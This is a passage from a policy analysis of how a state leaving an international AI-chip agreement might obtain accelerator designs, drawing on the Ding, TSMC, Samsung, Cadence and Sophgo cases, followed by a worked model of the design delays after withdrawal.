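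There is little sign that anyone used the material to make a chip. Ding founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* says that Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models. Prosecutors claimed that Ding meant to help two bodies controlled by the Chinese government develop custom AI chips, but the judge found too little evidence that he meant to benefit that government. His lawyers argued that nobody had proved any commercial use.

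The US State Department took a harsher view than the judge. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme) and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, and said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### Process secrets from TSMC and Samsung

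A former TSMC engineer, Chen Li-ming, received a 10-year sentence in Taiwan for stealing secrets about the company's most advanced process, 2 nm. He had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking equipment. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that between late 2023 and mid-2025 he repeatedly got former colleagues to give him confidential information, including secrets about the etching equipment TSMC uses at 2 nm.

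Chen wanted to help his new employer win more orders from TSMC. Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) reports that the court found he acted mainly to improve his own performance at work. TSMC said that the secrets had not gone to any third party, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026).

In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to 10 years and three TSMC employees to two to six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million). Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and one of the TSMC employees on 30 July, which made their sentences final (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)).

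In a newer case with a closer connection to China, prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager in July with copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). They linked the case to a Chinese company that analyses chip materials and said it grew out of an investigation into a suspected spy network tied to the Chinese military. No court has yet tested those claims.

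South Korea's best-known cases concern memory. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing the company's DRAM manufacturing technology to CXMT, the Chinese memory maker. CXMT makes DRAM of the same class, though outsiders can't tell how much of its progress came from Samsung's secrets. Better DRAM would ease a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it wouldn't give a state an accelerator design or the interface circuit (PHY) that connects the memory to the accelerator.

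In all these cases, the secrets would have helped makers of chips or chipmaking machines. None of the charges involved an accelerator layout, even though TSMC receives the finished layouts of most leading accelerators.

### Break-ins at chip companies

In August 2020 CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, reported that hackers it linked to mainland China had broken into at least seven chip companies in Taiwan over about two years. The hackers seemed to want source code, software development kits and chip designs. CyCraft didn't name the victims. No prosecution appears to have followed, and nobody has publicly connected a chip to the stolen files.

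In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, published some of its software source code and threatened to release files on Nvidia's recent chips. The group wanted concessions from Nvidia and was not trying to manufacture a chip. The break-in shows that even the leading accelerator company can lose control of internal files, but it is not evidence that a withdrawing state could have made a chip from them.

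### Cadence's sales to a military university

In the best-documented case of covert purchase, China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) bought software and IP from Cadence. The university answers to the Chinese military's top command and builds the TianHe supercomputers. The US government put it on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American components in supercomputers that officials believed were being used to simulate nuclear explosions.

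Cadence's Chinese subsidiary went on selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS concluded that this was an alias for the university. The two shared staff, and Cadence's equipment stood on the university's campus. Between September 2015 and September 2020 the subsidiary made or attempted 56 unlicensed sales and loans, worth about $45.3 million. Adding up BIS's list by year gives these totals in millions of dollars:

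| Year | Hardware, including loans | Software | IP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 1.2 | under 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2018 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| 2019 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 2020, to 1 September | 13.5 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 18.5 |

The university's purchases grew every year after 2016, so the listing did little to restrain them. The IP purchases totaled about $10.8 million.

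Many people at Cadence had reason to know who the customer was. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* says the company's export control officer warned staff about the university on the day of the listing. Three months later the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters. Employees in China hid the connection from the compliance staff, and the sales team earned commissions.

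Finance staff outside China also had warning signs. Cadence had reviewed the customer's credit since 2011 without seeing its financial accounts, and in April 2020 a credit manager reported finding almost no information about the customer in English or Chinese. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to it.

The alias worked largely because the people closest to the customer didn't challenge it. The case is therefore good evidence that a vendor's staff may not want to find out who is buying, but it does little to show that a shell company can deceive a careful vendor.

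In September 2020, after a change in the export rules, Cadence's American lawyers reviewed its customers more closely and stopped the sales. Cadence then agreed to move the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with the university, and transferred the software and IP between November 2020 and February 2021. It stopped dealing with Phytium that March, before transferring any hardware, and the US government put Phytium on the Entity List in April. The alias didn't go on the list until June 2022, more than seven years after the university.

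In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in combined penalties. That is about three times the value of the transactions, but only about 3 percent of the company's 2024 revenue. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025) also includes three years' probation. The department counts at least 59 exports and BIS counts 56, and neither explains the difference.

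There is some evidence that the acquired tools were used. BIS says that Phytium supplied processors for the TianHe supercomputers, and cites press reports that Phytium used American design tools for chips in a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. BIS doesn't link any specific sale to a specific chip.

For a state short of design tools, buying under an alias is better than stealing the software, because a thief gets no support from the vendor. Cadence's engineers repaired equipment on the university's campus, and the company invited university staff to training abroad. The university had a way to get the licence keys that Cadence withheld from three companies that were also blacklisted.

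Covert purchasing is less useful for IP, because a vendor can sell only the blocks it has made. Cadence's sales plan for 2019 mentioned a 7 nm project, and SMIC wasn't yet making 7 nm-class chips, so the university was probably designing for a foreign foundry. Any interface blocks it bought for that foundry would have been no help in a Chinese fab.

### What would change after a withdrawal

The university could hide among thousands of Chinese companies that were free to buy from Cadence. If a coalition cut off the whole country, any buyer there would be suspect, and the state would need a company abroad to order for it. The state could still obtain software that way, but it would struggle to get vendor engineers to install and repair emulators in a secret laboratory.

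The expert Richardson and Aarne consulted about cloud software thought vendors would also need measures such as on-site audits. Cadence's record suggests that audits by the vendor wouldn't be enough. Cadence kept selling even though its technicians had seen the campus and one had described it as a military base. Inspectors who answered to the coalition and earned no commission would have had less reason to overlook that.

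### Sophgo and the ownership of a design

Huawei used a different kind of concealment to obtain dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Huawei had its own accelerator design but had lost access to its foundry, and TSMC reportedly made the dies on orders placed by Sophgo.

The dies measure about 665 mm² and a wafer holds around 80 of them, so TSMC would have processed at least 36,000 wafers to make the 2.9 million that SemiAnalysis counted. TSMC had the complete layout throughout, but a layout doesn't show who owns it, and a customer can claim the design as its own. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted Washington after TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei accelerator in 2024. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo has denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

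This route would help only a state that already had a chip design. The state could build up a stock of foreign-made chips before breaking out, which would make porting the design to its own fab less urgent. The checks on chip designers that BIS introduced in 2025 should make a repeat harder, at least for large chips at foundries that follow US rules.

### Thefts that nobody has found

These cases are a poor sample of thefts because all of them came to light. Most of the convicted thieves were employees who copied documents to advance their own careers and left records on their employers' systems. A state intelligence service would presumably be more careful. The small number of known accelerator thefts could mean that such thefts are rare or that the successful ones remain secret, and the court records don't show which.

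These cases give a rough idea of how long discovery takes. Prosecutors charged Ding 22 months after his first upload. TSMC reported Chen to the authorities one and a half to two years after he began asking for secrets. Cadence kept selling to the university for five and a half years after the listing. Each period is longer than the 12 months' notice that Scher and colleagues propose, and counting thefts still undiscovered would lengthen the average.

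Suppose that every theft is eventually discovered, at a constant rate and after two years on average. The chance of discovery within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−t/2). If a theft begins on the day a state gives notice, the chance is 39 percent over 12 months and 15 percent over the 4 months Finke recommends. In both cases, the remaining members would more likely than not still be unaware of the theft when the state left.

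A laboratory that took apart an accelerator made from stolen RTL might recognise the arrangement of its blocks, as analysts have done with Huawei's dies, and so expose the theft. But that evidence would be available only after production had started, and a state that stole RTL for a breakout would have good reason to keep it out of any chip it sold before then.

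## A worked estimate of the delay that design would add

Whether a state designs, ports or steals its accelerator, the work delays production only if the fab is ready first. A simple model can estimate that delay. All dates are in months from the day the state leaves the agreement:

start of production wafers = (the later of F and D) + M + p × R

F is the date the fab is ready to run accelerator wafers, and D is the date engineers finish a verified layout. M is the time it takes to make the masks, run the first wafers and test the chips. There is a probability p that those chips have a serious fault, in which case a respin adds R months.

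D, the months of design work left when the state leaves, depends on how early the engineers start. If the design work takes W months and they do E months of it before then, D = W − E, or zero if they have already finished. E equals the notice period if they start on the day the state gives notice, and it is longer if they start secretly before that. In the model, the fab gets no similar head start, because inspectors can watch a factory until the state leaves.

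The missing layout therefore adds D − F months if D is later than F, and nothing otherwise. For example, if a port takes 13 months and the state gives 4 months' notice, the layout is ready 9 months after the state leaves (D = 9). If the fab needs 6 months (F = 6), the missing layout adds 3 months.

### The inputs

Part of M is fairly well documented. A 2019 industry survey of 599,536 masks from 11 companies, listed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, found that a mask for a 7 to 10 nm process took 11 days on average. Mask shops work on many masks at once, and a fab can begin once it has the first few.

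The first wafers take longer. According to an older Semiconductor Engineering article, *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a fab needs 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer, and a 7 nm process without EUV has 80 to 85 layers, for a total of 80 to 128 days. Wafers spend most of that time waiting for a free machine, so priority wafers get through much faster. A fab also runs a new process more slowly at first.

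Packaging and factory testing add 4 to 8 weeks, according to the trade association ECIA. Together these steps take 4 to 6.4 months. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC* (2025) gives six months from tape-out to finished chip, which is within that range. Engineers then have to find out whether the chip works, which might take two months if they hurry. The model uses 7 months for M.

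There is much less evidence for F. The closest comparison is Nvidia's H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market that was already in production when the United States stopped its sale in April 2025. Nvidia cancelled its orders and TSMC gave the production lines to other customers, according to TrendForce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said restarting the supply chain would take nine months (OODAloop's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*). If making and packaging the chips accounted for about five of those months, getting the fab and its suppliers ready accounted for the other four. A state could take over its own production lines faster than Nvidia could win them back from TSMC's other customers, but it might have more trouble getting HBM.

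F could also be much longer. SemiAnalysis says SMIC struggled to get Huawei's Ascend dies into production, and that Huawei relied on the dies from TSMC through 2024 and 2025. Since nobody has a good estimate of F for a declared fab, the model uses values of 1, 6 and 12 months.

The design times come mostly from the earlier estimates. The low estimate for a port is 8 months, with 6 for physical design and 2 for new memory blocks and other changes. The high estimate is 18 months, based on Huawei's Ascend 910B, which appeared in a company document 25 months after TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, minus 7 months for M. A new accelerator takes 12 to 24 months to tape out, and the 18 to 24 months in Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* falls in the upper half of that range.

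The range leaves out OpenAI's nine months because a withdrawing state would probably lack the same advantages. Tom's Hardware partly credits the speed to Broadcom's reuse of its own circuits, and Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI already had about 20 chip engineers in October 2024. Reuters' sources expected OpenAI's first chip to tape out in the first half of 2025, but Jalapeño taped out in November 2025. The sources described a chip for training, whereas Jalapeño is for running models, so OpenAI may have changed its plan as well as fallen behind schedule.

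"Frozen tools" means that vendors stop all updates and support on the day the state gives notice, but the installed programs keep running. The model adds 3 months to a port and 6 months to a new accelerator, because a new accelerator needs far more verification and losing emulators would delay it more. If the programs stopped running, a state without domestic tools could not finish either project.

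The chance of a serious fault is also a guess. First-silicon success used to be about 30 percent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and Siemens puts it at 5 percent in 2026, so 70 to 95 percent of projects need at least one respin. But a government could use many chips that a company would send back, so the model uses a 50 percent chance of a respin with current tools and 70 percent with frozen ones.

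In the table, "measured" means the number comes from companies' production records, "reported" means a company, analyst or trade source stated it, and "assumed" means it is a judgement.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mask | 11 days | Measured |
| First wafers in the fab | 80–128 days | Reported |
| Packaging and factory testing | 4–8 weeks | Reported |
| Engineers' tests of the first chips | 2 months | Assumed |
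| Design time if the fab already makes an accelerator | 0 | Reported |
| Design time for a port | 13 months (8–18) | Low end assumed, high end based on reported dates |
| Design time for a new accelerator | 18 months (12–24) | Assumed, with similar reported figures |
| Extra design time with frozen tools | 3 months for a port, 6 for a new chip | Assumed |
| Chance of a respin | 50%, or 70% with frozen tools | Assumed |
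| Length of a respin | 6.5 months (5–8) | Assumed |
| Fab ready | 1, 6 or 12 months | Assumed |
| Notice period | 4 or 12 months | Proposed by Finke and by Scher and colleagues |

The only measured input is also one of the smallest.

### Three states

The first state already makes an accelerator in its own fab, as China does, so it has no design work to do. Frozen tools add no delay until it wants a better chip. An archived layout might need new sign-off, but engineers could probably finish that during even a 4-month notice period.

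The second state has the RTL for an accelerator that a foreign foundry makes, and its engineers have to port it. The third has an advanced fab but no accelerator design. The figures for the third state are probably optimistic, because they assume an experienced team.

The next table shows how many months the missing layout would add. A zero means that the fab is the limit.

| Notice | State | Tools | Layout ready (D) | Fab ready at 1 month | Fab ready at 6 months | Fab ready at 12 months |
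|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Already makes one | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months | Ports a design | Current | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 months | Ports a design | Frozen | 12 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 months | Designs a new one | Current | 14 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 months | Designs a new one | Frozen | 20 | 19 | 14 | 8 |
| 12 months | Already makes one | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | Ports a design | Current | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
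| 12 months | Ports a design | Frozen | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | Designs a new one | Current | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | Designs a new one | Frozen | 12 | 11 | 6 | 0 |

For the two states without a finished layout, design is the limit in 10 of 12 combinations with 4 months' notice and in 4 of 12 with 12 months' notice. A longer notice period gives the other members more warning but also lets the state do more of its design work before leaving.

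Secret work would shorten these delays further. Suppose the fab needs 6 months and the notice period is 4 months. To have the layout ready when the fab is, engineers with current tools would have to start a port 3 months before the state gave notice, or a new accelerator 8 months before.

A new accelerator started that early would probably breach the limits on chip design in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Porting an existing chip to a less dense process might not, since the ported chip would be no better than the original. The draft would let inspectors interview people who had worked on restricted research and place auditors in selected high-risk organisations. But if ports are legal, inspectors who found one under way would have no violation to report.

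### Chips that have never worked before

The zeros in the table understate the advantage of a state that already makes an accelerator. Its layout has produced working chips, so it needs at most a new set of masks before starting production. The other two states have to wait for their first chips and may then have to correct the design.

The respin adds an average of about 3 months with current tools (0.5 × 6.5) and about 4.5 months with frozen ones (0.7 × 6.5). These averages are somewhat misleading, because a state would lose either nothing or about 6.5 months, or more if it needed a second respin.

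For a port with current tools, 12 months' notice and a fab that needs 6 months, the table shows no delay because the layout is ready before the fab. But the first production wafers start after about 6 + 7 + 3 = 16 months, compared with a little over 6 for the state with a proven design. With 4 months' notice, they start after about 19 months for the port and about 24 for a new accelerator. With frozen tools, the new accelerator takes about 32 months.

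A state could avoid some of this wait by taking a risk on untested chips, or by running test wafers before it left, if it could hide them among the fab's other work. A state with a ready layout and 12 months' notice would have a strong reason to try.

### Accepting a worse chip

A state can also save time by finishing the design less carefully, but each wafer then provides less computing power. If this saves s months and loses a fraction L of the computing power per wafer, the more carefully designed chip catches up in total computing power s ÷ L months after production of the less carefully designed chip begins, assuming that the fab runs the same number of wafers per month either way.

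The earlier example of weaker design software gave a loss of about 17 percent. If a state accepted that loss to skip 3 months of placement and routing, the worse chip would stay ahead in total computing power produced for 3 ÷ 0.17, or nearly 18 months. Even a chip with half the computing power per wafer would stay ahead for a year if it arrived 6 months sooner. The state could also switch to the better layout when it was ready, so it would lose little by starting with the worse one unless HBM was scarce, because weaker processors would then use up memory stacks that better ones could have used.

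### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from a middle case with 4 months' notice, current tools and a fab that is ready after 6 months. In the middle case, the missing layout adds 3 months of delay for a port and 8 for a new accelerator.

| Input changed | Delay for a port | Delay for a new accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Design time, from shortest to longest | 0 to 8 months | 2 to 14 months |
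| Fab ready, from 12 months to 1 | 0 to 8 months | 2 to 13 months |
| Notice period, from 12 months to 4 | 0 to 3 months | 0 to 8 months |
| Tools, from current to frozen | 3 to 6 months | 8 to 14 months |

The estimated delay depends most on how long the design work takes, and almost as much on how soon the fab is ready. Freezing the design tools matters less than either, at least while the old programs still run. If frozen tools slowed the work twice as much as assumed, a port would be 9 months late instead of 6.

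The HBM interface could affect the design time more than the rest of the port. All these figures assume that the state has an HBM interface circuit (PHY) that works on its own process. If it doesn't, engineers might need a year to design one (an assumption) and another year to prove it, judging by the time between the tape-out and demonstration of GUC's HBM4 PHY. A port or a new accelerator would then take about 24 months to design, and either would be 14 months late. A state that had stolen a complete set of RTL would gain almost nothing from it until the PHY worked.
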